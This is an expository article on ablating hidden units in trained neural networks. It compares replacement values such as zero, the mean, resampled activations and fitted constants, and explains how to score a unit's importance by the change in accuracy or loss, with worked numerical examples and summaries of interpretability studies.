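# Erasing hidden units in a neural network to measure their importance and test whether removal improves performance

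## Hidden units and what it means to erase one

Erasing hidden units, which many researchers call ablation, is a way of studying a trained neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an answer through a long series of intermediate numbers. To erase a hidden unit, the experimenter fixes one of those numbers at a set value, leaves the rest of the program alone and checks how the answers change. Usually they get worse, but often they hardly change, and sometimes they improve. The technique therefore interests people who want to improve networks as well as people who want to understand them.

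The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of a brain and, if some behaviour gets worse, infer that the region helps to produce it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation in networks as the same kind of intervention. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* applied the idea to small networks to find units to remove. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) later used it to explain the decisions of networks that process language.

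Artificial networks are easier to experiment on than brains. Morcos and Barrett (2018) point out in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that a programmer can delete a single unit with a precision neuroscientists cannot match. The programmer can also restore the unit immediately and run the same inputs through the intact network for comparison.

### Layers, activations and the forward pass

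A neural network computes in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, and the output layer holds one number for each possible answer. The layers in between are called hidden because their values are neither supplied as data nor read as the answer. A *hidden unit* is one of the numbers that such a layer computes, and its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits as an example. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 10 outputs, one for each digit.

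To get its activation, a unit multiplies each activation in the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function *f*. For unit *i*, with *j* running over the units of the previous layer:

a_i = f( Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i )

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0, as described in the *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Running an input through all the layers in order is called a *forward pass*. In a classification network, the largest output gives the answer.

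A toy case from Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, makes the arithmetic concrete. Three hidden units respond to features of an animal in a picture: paws (activation 0.17), two legs (0.98) and hair on the head only (0.76). Their weights towards the output "human" are 0.2, 12.7 and 10.0, and the bias is −9. The sum is 0.034 + 12.446 + 7.6 = 20.08, which leaves 11.08 after the bias. Towards "dog" the weights are 18.0, 0.05 and 0.05 and the bias is −5, so the total comes to −1.853 and ReLU turns it into 0. The answer is "human". (The sums printed in the notes differ a little, because some of the figures change between the text and the calculation.)

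The labels on these units are a teaching device, as Donner and colleagues warn. Training a real network produces units that respond to patterns in the data. No one specifies these patterns in advance, and people may or may not recognise a feature, such as paws, in them afterwards.

### Overriding one activation

The head-hair and two-legs units have similar activations and weights, but erasing them affects the answer differently. If the experimenter sets the head-hair unit to 0 and repeats the forward pass, the total for "human" drops from 11.08 to 3.48, "dog" stays at 0, and the answer does not change. Setting the two-legs unit to 0 instead lowers the total for "human" to −1.366, which ReLU turns into 0. Both outputs are then 0, so the network has no answer.

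Replacing the activation a_k of unit *k* with a value *r* shifts the sum inside each unit *i* of the next layer by w_ik (r − a_k). Those units then compute new activations, and the change carries through later layers to the output. Earlier layers and the other units in the same layer keep their values. With *r* = 0, the shift is −w_ik a_k, which removes the unit's contribution to the sum. If a ReLU unit is already at 0 on an input, setting it to zero changes nothing, so zeroing a unit that is active on only a few inputs can affect the output only on those inputs.

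There is more than one way to do this in code. Meyes and colleagues set all of a unit's incoming weights to zero. Their network had no biases and used ReLU, so this forced the unit's activation to 0 on every input. In a network with biases, the same edit would fix the unit's activation at f(b), which need not be zero, so the experimenter would also have to handle the bias.

The definition of a unit also depends on the type of network. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, slides a small filter across the image and records a response at each position. The responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Here the whole map counts as one hidden unit, so erasing the unit means overriding every number in the map.

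Erasing a unit tests its importance more directly than reading its weights, because a unit with large outgoing weights may still have little influence. Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons for this. The unit's effects on different units can cancel out. The units it feeds may already be near the limit of their range, or may have only weak outgoing connections. Or the unit may hold nearly the same value on all inputs, so that a constant could replace it.

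Looking at activations has a different weakness, since it does not show whether the network uses the information in them. A common method trains a second, simple classifier to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, caution that success shows only that the information is present. They cite a study of machine translation in which such a classifier recovered the tense about 90% of the time, but the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Erasure is an intervention, so it does show whether the output depends on the unit, at least for the inputs and replacement value that the experimenter used.

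### Erasure, pruning and dropout

Two other techniques also switch units off, and it is easy to confuse them with erasure.

Pruning removes units or weights permanently, often with further training so that the remaining weights can adjust. Erasing can make the same change to a network, as Meyes and colleagues note, but researchers erase a part to learn what it was doing and then put it back, whereas they prune to make the network smaller and faster. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) see no meaningful comparison between the two kinds of study because their aims are so different. That seems too strict, since Mozer and Smolensky used one measure of a unit's relevance both to understand their networks and to improve them.

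Dropout omits hidden units temporarily during training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They randomly omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time they presented a training example, to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units. After training, they used all the units and halved their outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active as during training. Erasing a unit from a trained network removes its contribution but leaves the other weights unchanged.

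The word "ablation" can mislead because it refers to two different procedures. Hütten and colleagues trace its use for technical systems to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed removing components and watching how performance changed. In machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" now often means building a second version of a system without some component, training it from the start, and comparing the two versions. The comparison shows whether the component is worth including, but it shows little about what the component does in a network that already has it, since a network trained without a part can learn to manage without it.

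Results from DETR, a network that locates and names objects in photographs, suggest how much the effect of leaving out part of a network before training can differ from the effect of removing it afterwards. DETR's encoder processes image features before any objects are picked out. When the developers trained the network without any encoder blocks, average precision was 3.9 percentage points lower. Hütten and colleagues instead took a trained DETR and zeroed a random half of the weights they targeted in the encoder's attention layers. A score for how well the predicted boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points. The two experiments used different measures and removed different parts, so these figures don't show a tenfold difference in importance. The results still surprised Hütten and colleagues, who had expected from the developers' experiments that the encoder would matter less than the decoder's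 attention layers.

### A worked example with three units

*Accuracy*, the share of examples that a network answers correctly, can show whether erasing units made the network worse. It is most informative on *held-out data*, which are examples not used to train the network or to choose which units to erase. It also needs to be compared with a baseline such as random guessing, which on average gets a third of the examples right when there are three equally common classes.

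*Loss* is a penalty that also depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct answer. The version used here is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If there are two possible answers and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still chooses correctly, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the loss on that example rises from 0.105 to 0.511.

In this example, a network chooses between two answers, and three hidden units, A, B and C, feed its last step. Each unit adds a positive or negative amount to the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. The network is right when the margin is above zero. The probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−margin), so the loss is ln(1 + e^−margin). Erasing a unit means setting its contribution to zero. The table gives the margin on five examples, with accuracy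 and mean loss below.

| Example | Contributions of A, B, C | Whole network | Without A | Without A and B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (each) | 2, 2, −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 (each) | 2, 2, −5 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 4 |
| 5 | −1, −1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Accuracy | | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Mean loss | | 0.607 | 1.370 | 2.538 | 0.440 |

A and B make identical contributions, so erasing B alone gives the same figures as erasing A alone.

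Erasing A leaves accuracy unchanged at three out of five but more than doubles the mean loss, so A has no effect by the first measure and matters a good deal by the second. Without A, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.73 on examples 1 and 2 and from 0.27 to 0.05 on examples 3 and 4, but none of these margins crosses zero. The erasure helps on example 5, though this is not visible in the average. A unit's *importance score* is the change in loss or accuracy that erasing it causes, counted as positive when the erasure does harm. The score therefore depends on the measure and on the examples that go into the average.

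Erasing A and B one at a time and looking only at accuracy would suggest that the network can do without both, but erasing them together lowers accuracy to 1/5. In examples 1 and 2, C contributes −1, and either A or B is enough to outweigh it. When A is erased, B still contributes the same 2 as before, which is enough. This is *redundancy*, and single erasures are a poor way to detect it. The loss partly reveals the problem, since each single erasure raises it by 0.763, but erasing both raises it by 1.930, which is more than the sum of the two single effects (1.525). Such overlaps are harder to detect in a network with thousands of units, where nobody can test every combination.

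Erasing C raises accuracy to 4/5 and lowers the mean loss to 0.440, which makes C a *harmful unit* on these five examples. Training may have left it in place because, as the table shows, it is the only unit that favours the correct answer on example 5. Without C, the network gets that example wrong but corrects two others. Whether erasing C helps therefore depends on which examples are in the test. With one more example like the fifth, accuracy would be 4/6 with or without C, and erasing C would raise the mean loss from 0.558 to 0.721.

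## Choosing the value that replaces an erased unit

Erasing a unit means setting its activation to some other value. The examples so far used zero, which is easy to program, but there are alternatives, and the choice can change how important the unit appears. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) count an erasure as complete only if the replacement carries no information about the current input. Zero meets this condition, as do the unit's average activation, its activation on an unrelated input, and a constant fitted to do as little damage as possible. These replacements all remove the same information, but they pass different values to the rest of the network.

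### A unit that sits near 5

Suppose a unit's activation *a* is 4, 5 or 6, each on a third of the inputs, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(11 − 2*a*), which gives 3, 1 or 0. If the experimenter sets *a* to 0, the next unit outputs 11 on every input. This removes the information that distinguished the three kinds of input. It also gives later layers a value nearly four times as large as any the unit produced before, although training adjusted their weights for values between 0 and 3.

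The table compares four replacements for this unit. The last column gives the mean squared change in the next unit's value, a simple measure of damage.

| Replacement for *a* | Value of *a* | Next unit | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 11 | 95.0 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Value from a random input | 4, 5 or 6 | 3, 1 or 0 | 3.11 |
| Best constant | 4.83 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

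No replacement that ignores the input can do better than 1.56, so that much of the damage comes from losing the information. Replacing with zero gives 95, and the other 93 or so comes from the choice of zero.

Li and Janson call the loss of the unit's information *deletion* and the misleading effect of the replacement value *spoofing*. In spoofing, the replacement may make the network treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may clash with the values of other units, creating a combination that no training input produced. Researchers often call such activations *off-distribution*, and training does not ensure that the network handles them sensibly.

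Write the activation as its average μ plus a deviation, a = μ + (a − μ). Setting it to zero changes the sum inside the next unit by −wμ − w(a − μ), where *w* is the connecting weight. In the example, −wμ is +10 on every input, while the other term never exceeds 2 in size. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, makes the same split, in which zero removes both parts and replacing the activation with its average removes only the deviation.

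The off-distribution value can also point in a particular direction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied units in four language models that help to judge whether a statement is true. They paired each statement with one of the opposite kind and placed every replacement value *v* on a single scale:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the unit's activations on the two statements in the pair, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement being tested. At λ = 1 the unit is unchanged. At λ = 0 its value is *m*, which doesn't indicate either kind of statement, and at λ = −1 it takes the value it has on the partner statement, which is of the opposite kind.

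If a unit's value is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, setting it to zero gives λ = −5 on the true statements and λ = +5 on the false ones. In both cases, the later layers receive a signal for "false" five times as strong as normal. Erasing the unit this way would probably hurt performance on true statements and might help on false ones, even though it removes the unit's information in both cases.

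### Zero, in the activation or in the weights

Setting r = 0 removes the unit's entire contribution, including any constant amount that later layers rely on. Zero is therefore the natural choice for predicting the effect of pruning without adjusting the remaining weights. If a ReLU unit is already at 0 on most inputs, setting r = 0 also leaves its output unchanged on those inputs.

Setting a unit's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its activation to zero, because either change removes exactly w_ik a_k from each sum in the next layer. Meyes and colleagues instead zeroed the incoming weights in a network without biases. That method is less reliable in networks with biases, because the unit then outputs a constant determined by whatever bias it happened to learn.

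The same problem arises in transformers, the design behind current language models, when their hidden units have biases. It doesn't arise in the four transformers that Ahmad and colleagues studied, because each hidden unit's activation is a product of two terms, each computed from a weighted sum without a bias. If the incoming weights are zero, both terms are zero and so is the activation.

*Batch normalisation* causes more trouble in image networks. This step, which usually comes between the weighted sum and the function *f*, subtracts a stored mean M, divides by a stored spread S, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another, β. With the incoming weights and any bias at zero, the sum is 0, but the activation is

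f(β − γM/S)

If γ = 1, β = 0.2, M = −1 and S = 0.5, a ReLU unit would still output 2.2 after its weights were set to zero. To silence it, the experimenter would also have to set γ and β to zero. Overriding the activation after *f* avoids this, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) stress in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that they used this method throughout.

Researchers who damage weights instead of activations also have to choose a replacement value. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares zero, the average of the whole weight matrix, and row and column averages. The overall average was so close to zero that using it instead of zero made little difference. Row and column averages did a similar amount of damage but made the generated text more variable.

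### The unit's average

For *n* inputs, the replacement is

r = (1/n) Σ_x a_k(x)

Replacing a unit's activation with its average, r, keeps the unit at its usual level but removes its response to individual inputs, so it is suited to testing whether that response matters. In a fully connected network, this has the same effect as deleting unit *k* and adding w_ik r to the bias of each unit *i* that it feeds, where w_ik is the weight from *k* to *i*. So if performance drops when a unit is set to zero but not when it is set to its average, changing a few biases could make up for removing the unit.

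In language models, the average usually has to be computed separately for each position in the text. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has a separate activation at every token. The replacement at position *t* is the unit's average activation at that position over all inputs long enough to reach it. Li and Janson, who averaged over 20,000 prompts, pooled the later positions because if only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, which reveals which prompt it is. They left the first position unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every input, and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, may read from it when no other token stands out.

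The average also depends on the dataset used to compute it. For the unit at 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, a balanced dataset gives an average of 5, which is neutral. If nine statements in ten are true, the average is 5.8, and replacing the unit's value with it makes the unit signal "true" on every input.

An average can also be a value that the unit never takes. If a unit is at 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, its average is 5. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a unit in the language model RoBERTa whose activations had two peaks, neither at zero. They proposed using the most common value instead, which they calculated by sorting a unit's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one.

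### Its value on another input

*Resampling* takes the unit's activation from a different, randomly chosen input x′:

r = a_k(x′)

Replacing a unit's activation with its activation on another input tests whether the network needs the value specific to the original input. The replacement is always a value that the unit really takes, but this only partly solves the off-distribution problem. The other units still hold values from the original input, and the combination may never have occurred in the network before.

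Resampling can also give the network false information, in addition to removing the true information. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs and two answers that relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the best it could do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

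In a more careful version, the second input matches the first in everything except the detail under study. For example, in a popular test called *indirect object identification*, a language model has to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob find a bone and Alice gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Bob". In the matched sentence, Charlie and David replace Alice and Bob, and every other word stays the same. Replacing a unit's activation on the first sentence with its activation on the second changes the information it carries about the names and preserves most of the rest. The erasure is incomplete because the replacement still carries some information about the original sentence.

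Matched pairs are not always available. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" differ by one word, but "not" shifts every later token by one position, so the activations no longer line up.

Random replacements also add noise to the score. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement for each attention head and reuses it in every condition, so differences between conditions cannot come from different draws.

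### A constant fitted to the loss

Li and Janson's own proposal, *optimal ablation*, is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin_a E_x L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact network's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the unit fixed at *a*, and L measures how far apart they are. The search starts from the average and adjusts the constant by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. The score estimates how well the network could perform without the unit's information if the replacement value itself caused as little disruption as possible.

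No complete erasure gives a lower loss than fixing the unit at the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss with the unit fixed at *a*. If the replacement is random and independent of the input, the loss is the average of g(a) over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than the smallest value of *g*. Zero and the unit's mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss than the best one. The mean is guaranteed to be the best constant only under special conditions, for example if the network's output depends linearly on the unit and L is squared distance. The ReLU in the example above breaks that condition, so the best constant there was 4.83 instead of 5.

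Li and Janson tested the method with indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They separately erased each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. An MLP block is a small network with one hidden layer that processes each token on its own. For the median component, using the fitted constant caused 11.1% as much loss as using zero, 33.0% as much as using the average and 17.7% as much as resampling. On that evidence, most of what the usual methods measured on this task was spoofing. The choice of value also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson considered matched pairs the best of the earlier methods, and the rank correlation with that method was 0.907 for the fitted constant, 0.825 for the average and 0.590 for zero.

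The method needs a separate optimisation for each component, and the best constant may lie outside the component's normal range. Li and Janson limited this risk for attention heads by allowing only constants that a head's output weights could pass on.

The loss used to choose the constant compares the erased network's outputs with the intact network's, not with the correct answers. The intact network has a loss of zero and no erasure can go lower, so this loss cannot show that erasing a harmful unit improves performance. Measuring the loss against the correct answers would fix this, but the search would then tune the constant to make the network more accurate, which is a small amount of extra training. Any gain would partly reflect that tuning, and it would need to appear on held-out data too.

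### Zero against the average in real networks

Morcos and colleagues compared setting erased feature maps to zero with setting them to their average activation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. As they erased more feature maps, using the average damaged performance significantly more than using zero, so they used zero in all their experiments.

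This result looks odd beside the unit near 5, and they did not explain it. One likely reason is that their networks used ReLU, which makes a feature map exactly 0 wherever its pattern is absent, so zero is an ordinary value. They computed the average separately for each element of the map, which would give a faint response across the whole image, and perhaps no single photograph produces such a response. They also erased many maps together, so the result may not hold for every map on its own.

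In transformers the case for zero is weaker. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call it an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Many of the activations that researchers erase in transformers can be positive or negative, with no ReLU to make zero a resting point. In practice, though, the average is often close to zero as well. Pochinkov and colleagues found this for most of the attention units they examined, with a minority centred elsewhere. They erased a random half of the attention units in four transformers, with these results:

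| Accuracy (%) | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Average | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

The three constants had similar effects, and in the image model, which units were erased mattered more than which constant replaced them. Resampling did much more damage, but this version was unusually harsh because it took replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels instead of ordinary examples.

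Later work shows that replacing units' activations with zero or with their average has similar effects when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes an experiment that erased the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical patterns, using each method in turn. In five language models whose average activations were almost exactly zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. Li and Janson also used GPT-2 when they found large differences between methods, so their figures may overstate the problem for newer models.

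Li and Subramani provide the broadest comparison. They tested five language models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they used two automatic methods to select a *circuit*, a set of components that seems responsible for the model's answers. They then erased each circuit by replacing its values with zero, measured the loss of accuracy on every task, and repeated the experiment with position-specific averages instead.

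For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy loss from replacing erased components with zero and the loss from replacing them with the average had a correlation of 0.97 under both selection methods. For circuits made of individual hidden units in the MLP blocks, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80 under the two methods. These circuits included only members that appeared in at least half of the examples. Stricter thresholds gave correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.91 to 0.98 for individual units.

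Li and Subramani conclude that their findings hold under either replacement, and the correlations support this. But results can correlate highly and still differ in size. Erasing a task's own circuit of individual units reduced accuracy on that task more than erasing another task's circuit did, and with one selection method the mean difference was 29.4 percentage points with zero and 36.1 with the average. They also measured how much more damage erasing a circuit did than erasing a random set of the same size, as a share of the original accuracy. In one Llama model, this share was 0.49 with zero and 0.36 with the average. The two replacements may agree less for a single unit, because a typical circuit of individual units contained hundreds or thousands of them, whose peculiarities could average out.

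*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Erasing units tied to a task's domain hurt performance on that task more than erasing units tied to other domains, whether the erased units were set to zero, to their average values, or to their values on matched inputs.

The least damaging replacement is not always the most accurate one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reverses the usual experiment by keeping a circuit and replacing everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was a resampled value. Zero did better because it silenced the components outside the circuit that normally push against the predicted answer.

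### Matching the value to the question

A histogram of the unit's activations is a good place to start. If most of them are at or near zero, replacing them with zero or with their average will usually give similar scores, and zero is simpler. If they cluster around 5, zero is far from the unit's usual values, so a large effect from setting the unit to zero is weak evidence about the information it carries.

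Beyond that, the choice depends on the purpose:

- To predict what pruning will do, use zero. If the person pruning will also adjust the biases, use the average or a fitted constant, because the adjusted biases can supply it.
- To find out whether a unit's response to its inputs matters, use the average over a balanced dataset, computed per position for text.
- To find out whether the unit carries one particular detail, such as a name, use matched inputs that differ only in that detail.
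- To estimate the least that losing the unit's information could cost, use a fitted constant and test it on data that played no part in the fitting.

*Thinking Sparks!* departs from this list for a practical reason. It replaces erased attention heads with zero because the versions of the average that were feasible to compute often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads in the narrow sense of complete removal. Using zero is a reasonable compromise as long as the conclusion is limited in this way.

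It is worth reporting results for a second replacement value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value, the measure and the reference data, and that papers often leave these choices implicit. Zero and the unit's average activation take little compute to compare. If erasing a unit hurts performance only when zero replaces its activation, the network probably needs the unit's constant level more than its response to inputs. If erasing it improves accuracy only with zero, the gain may come from the fixed shift this causes in the next layer, and changing a few biases might achieve the same without removing the unit.

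## Scoring a unit by the change its erasure makes

After choosing a replacement value, the experimenter runs a set of examples through the intact network and records its answer to each one, along with the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The experimenter then sets one unit's activation to the replacement value and runs the same examples again. The difference between the two records is the unit's importance score. The intact run is needed only once, so scoring *n* units takes *n* + 1 runs over the data.

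Only the erasure should differ between runs. Dropout has to be off, since it would silence a different random set of units each time. Batch normalisation has to use the mean and spread stored during training. If it recomputes them from the current examples, it rescales the activations after the erasure and can hide part of the effect. It is also useful to keep the result for each example as well as the averages, because an average change near zero can mean that the unit did nothing, or that erasing it helped on some examples and hurt on others.

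### Accuracy and mean loss

The accuracy score is the intact network's accuracy minus its accuracy with the unit erased. The loss score is the average of L_erased − L_intact over the examples. Both are positive when erasing the unit worsens performance.

Accuracy is the easier of the two to interpret, but it is coarse. It changes only when an answer changes, so on 1,000 examples it moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points. It also counts lucky guesses. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model each four-option question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and gave credit only for at least two correct answers. Random guessing gets a single question right 25% of the time but passes this test only about 16% of the time.

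They also divide the change in accuracy by the original accuracy, which makes the same drop look bigger on tasks where the model was weaker at the start. One of their models, LLaMA 2-7B, started at 43% on a task about finding phrases and 60% on one about classifying names. A six-point fall would count as 14% on phrases and 10% on names. Their formula takes the absolute value of the change, so the score doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, and they have to separately mark the cases where it moved the wrong way.

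Mean loss also registers smaller changes, which makes it suitable for single units because their effects are often slight. However, a few examples can dominate it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an erasure lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.0001 on one example in a hundred and does nothing to the other 99. Mean loss rises by 0.09, about as much as if the probability had dropped from 0.9 to 0.82 on all hundred. The network gets one more answer wrong in the first case and none in the second, so accuracy is worth reporting alongside the loss.

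Some researchers use the gap between the network's raw scores for the correct answer and one wrong answer, like the margin in the three-unit example. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) point out in *AtP* that this gap depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks, and that the choice may mean little when several completions are plausible. They used the negative log probability of the correct token instead.

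### Relative loss and its sign

Li and colleagues used a relative version of the loss score in their 2016 study of erasure in language networks. They write the loss as S = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label, and their equation for a unit's importance averages

(S − S_erased) / S

over the examples. As printed, this is negative for important units. For the earlier fall in P from 0.9 to 0.6, for instance, the score is −3.85. Their text describes S as the log-likelihood, which is log P without the minus sign, but switching to that changes nothing, because the minus signs above and below the line cancel.

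In their tables, however, harm is positive. The tables apply the equation to words deleted from film reviews, and the highest score is 104, for "masterpiece". The printed equation equals 1 − S_erased/S, which can never exceed 1, so a score of 104 is impossible under it. The tables must follow

(S_erased − S) / S

which has the same sign as the accuracy and loss scores above.

A more serious problem than the choice of sign is that the score has a lower limit but no upper limit. Erasing a unit can at best reduce the loss on an example to zero, for a score of −1, but it can multiply the loss any number of times. Suppose erasing a unit changes the network's predictions on two examples, each with two possible answers. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on the first, for a score of +3.85, and rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on the second, for a score of −0.86. The average score of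 +1.49 makes the unit look important, even though erasing it lowers mean loss from 0.857 to 0.367 and raises accuracy from 1/2 to 2/2.

This happens because dividing by S gives the most weight to examples on which the network was already confident and correct. Here the example that started at 0.9 has 15 times the weight of the one that started at 0.2. A score of about 104 could come from a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35, which is serious, or from 0.999 to 0.9, which hardly matters. The score can also understate the harm. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.95 on one example and from 0.2 to 0.1 on another, the average relative score is −0.04, even though mean loss rises by 0.32.

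The problem occurs even in the three-unit network from the start. Erasing unit C raised the network's accuracy and lowered its mean loss, but C's average relative score is positive.

| Score | Unit A | Unit C |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 0 | −0.2 |
| Rise in mean loss | +0.763 | −0.167 |
| Relative loss, averaged over examples | +2.59 | +0.51 |
| Rise in mean loss, divided by intact mean loss | +1.26 | −0.28 |
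| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring sign | 0.837 | 0.893 |

Most of C's relative score comes from example 5, where the loss rises to nearly seven times its original value. A simple fix is to average the losses before dividing, as in the fourth row. The resulting relative score always has the same sign as the change in mean loss.

The last row matters because some methods deliberately discard the sign. When Kramár and colleagues estimate a component's effect, they take the absolute value on each pair of prompts before averaging, so that effects in opposite directions don't cancel. This is sensible for finding components that have an effect, but no use for identifying harmful ones. C scores slightly higher than A, but the absolute value doesn't show that the network performs better without C.

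### Hidden units in small tagging networks

Li and colleagues also scored hidden units in networks that label words for features such as part of speech, named entities, prefixes and suffixes. Each network took in word vectors, lists of 50 numbers that each stand for a word, and passed them through two hidden layers of 50 units. For the tagging tasks, the input was a five-word window containing the word to be labelled and its neighbours. The hidden units used tanh, which squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and computed its relative score.

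A few dimensions of the word vectors dominated the scores in the input layer, while scores in the higher layers were generally lower and more even. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks draw on a few important inputs and then spread the information across many units, so that the final decision depends less on any single unit.

That is plausible, but the kind of redundancy A and B showed would also produce low, even scores. Erasing units one at a time can't distinguish the two explanations.

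The study also reports little about harmful hidden units. It displays the hidden-unit scores as heatmaps on a logarithmic scale, which can't show zero or negative numbers unless they are transformed first. It reports negative scores only for words. It gives no accuracy figures for networks with a hidden unit erased, so it doesn't show whether erasing one ever raised accuracy. Since the relative score can make a harmful unit look important, as it did with C, the lack of reported harmful units is weak evidence that there were none.

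A small set of units can matter a great deal in much larger networks. Li, Pang and colleagues used a gradient-based score to rank the units in LLaMA 2-7B by how much they seemed to help with a task, then set the top 100 to zero, about 0.03% of the units in the model's MLP blocks. Accuracy over four tasks fell by an average of 42% of its original value, while silencing 100 random units did no harm on average. The selected units were mostly in the middle and top layers, so importance was not spread evenly across the model for these tasks. The experiment differs too much from the 2016 one to overturn it, since Li, Pang and colleagues erased 100 chosen units together and measured accuracy, while Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single units and measured relative loss.

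### Counting the runs in a large model

The tagging networks had 100 hidden units, so scoring them all took 101 runs. A language model with 7 billion parameters has roughly 350,000 hidden units in its MLP blocks alone. This count is the number of layers times the number of hidden units in each. The layer sizes in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) give 36,864 for GPT-2 small and 458,752 for Llama-3.1-8B.

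With 1,000 prompts, scoring 350,000 units takes about 350 million forward passes, or about four days at 1,000 passes a second. Erasing a unit leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the experimenter can store their activations and restart each run at the erased unit's layer. On average this saves about half the work, but scoring every unit would still take about two days.

To find out where in the text a unit matters, the experimenter has to erase it separately at every token, so the number of erasures grows much faster. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion separate targets on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which needs its own forward pass.

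### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Training already relies on an efficient way to measure how the loss responds to small changes. A single *backward pass* works from the output back to the input and computes the slope of the loss with respect to every activation in the network. Together, these slopes form the *gradient*.

To turn a slope into an estimate of erasure, hold everything fixed except one unit's activation *a* on one input, and treat the loss L as a function of *a*. For a change of size δ, Taylor's theorem gives

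L(a + δ) − L(a) ≈ δ(dL/da) + (δ²/2)(d²L/da²)

Erasing the unit to zero means δ = −a, so

change in loss ≈ −a(dL/da) + (a²/2)(d²L/da²)

The *first-order estimate* of the change in loss keeps only the term −a(dL/da). If the activation is positive and raising it would raise the loss, the estimate is negative and the unit looks harmful on that input. For a replacement value *r* other than zero, the change in activation δ is r − a. δ must be multiplied by the slope dL/da on each input before averaging, because a unit's activation and slope often vary together.

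When a unit has many activations on one input, such as one at each position in a feature map or a passage of text, the first-order estimate of the effect of erasing them all is the sum of −a(dL/da) over the positions. The second-order estimate also needs terms for how each pair of positions interacts.

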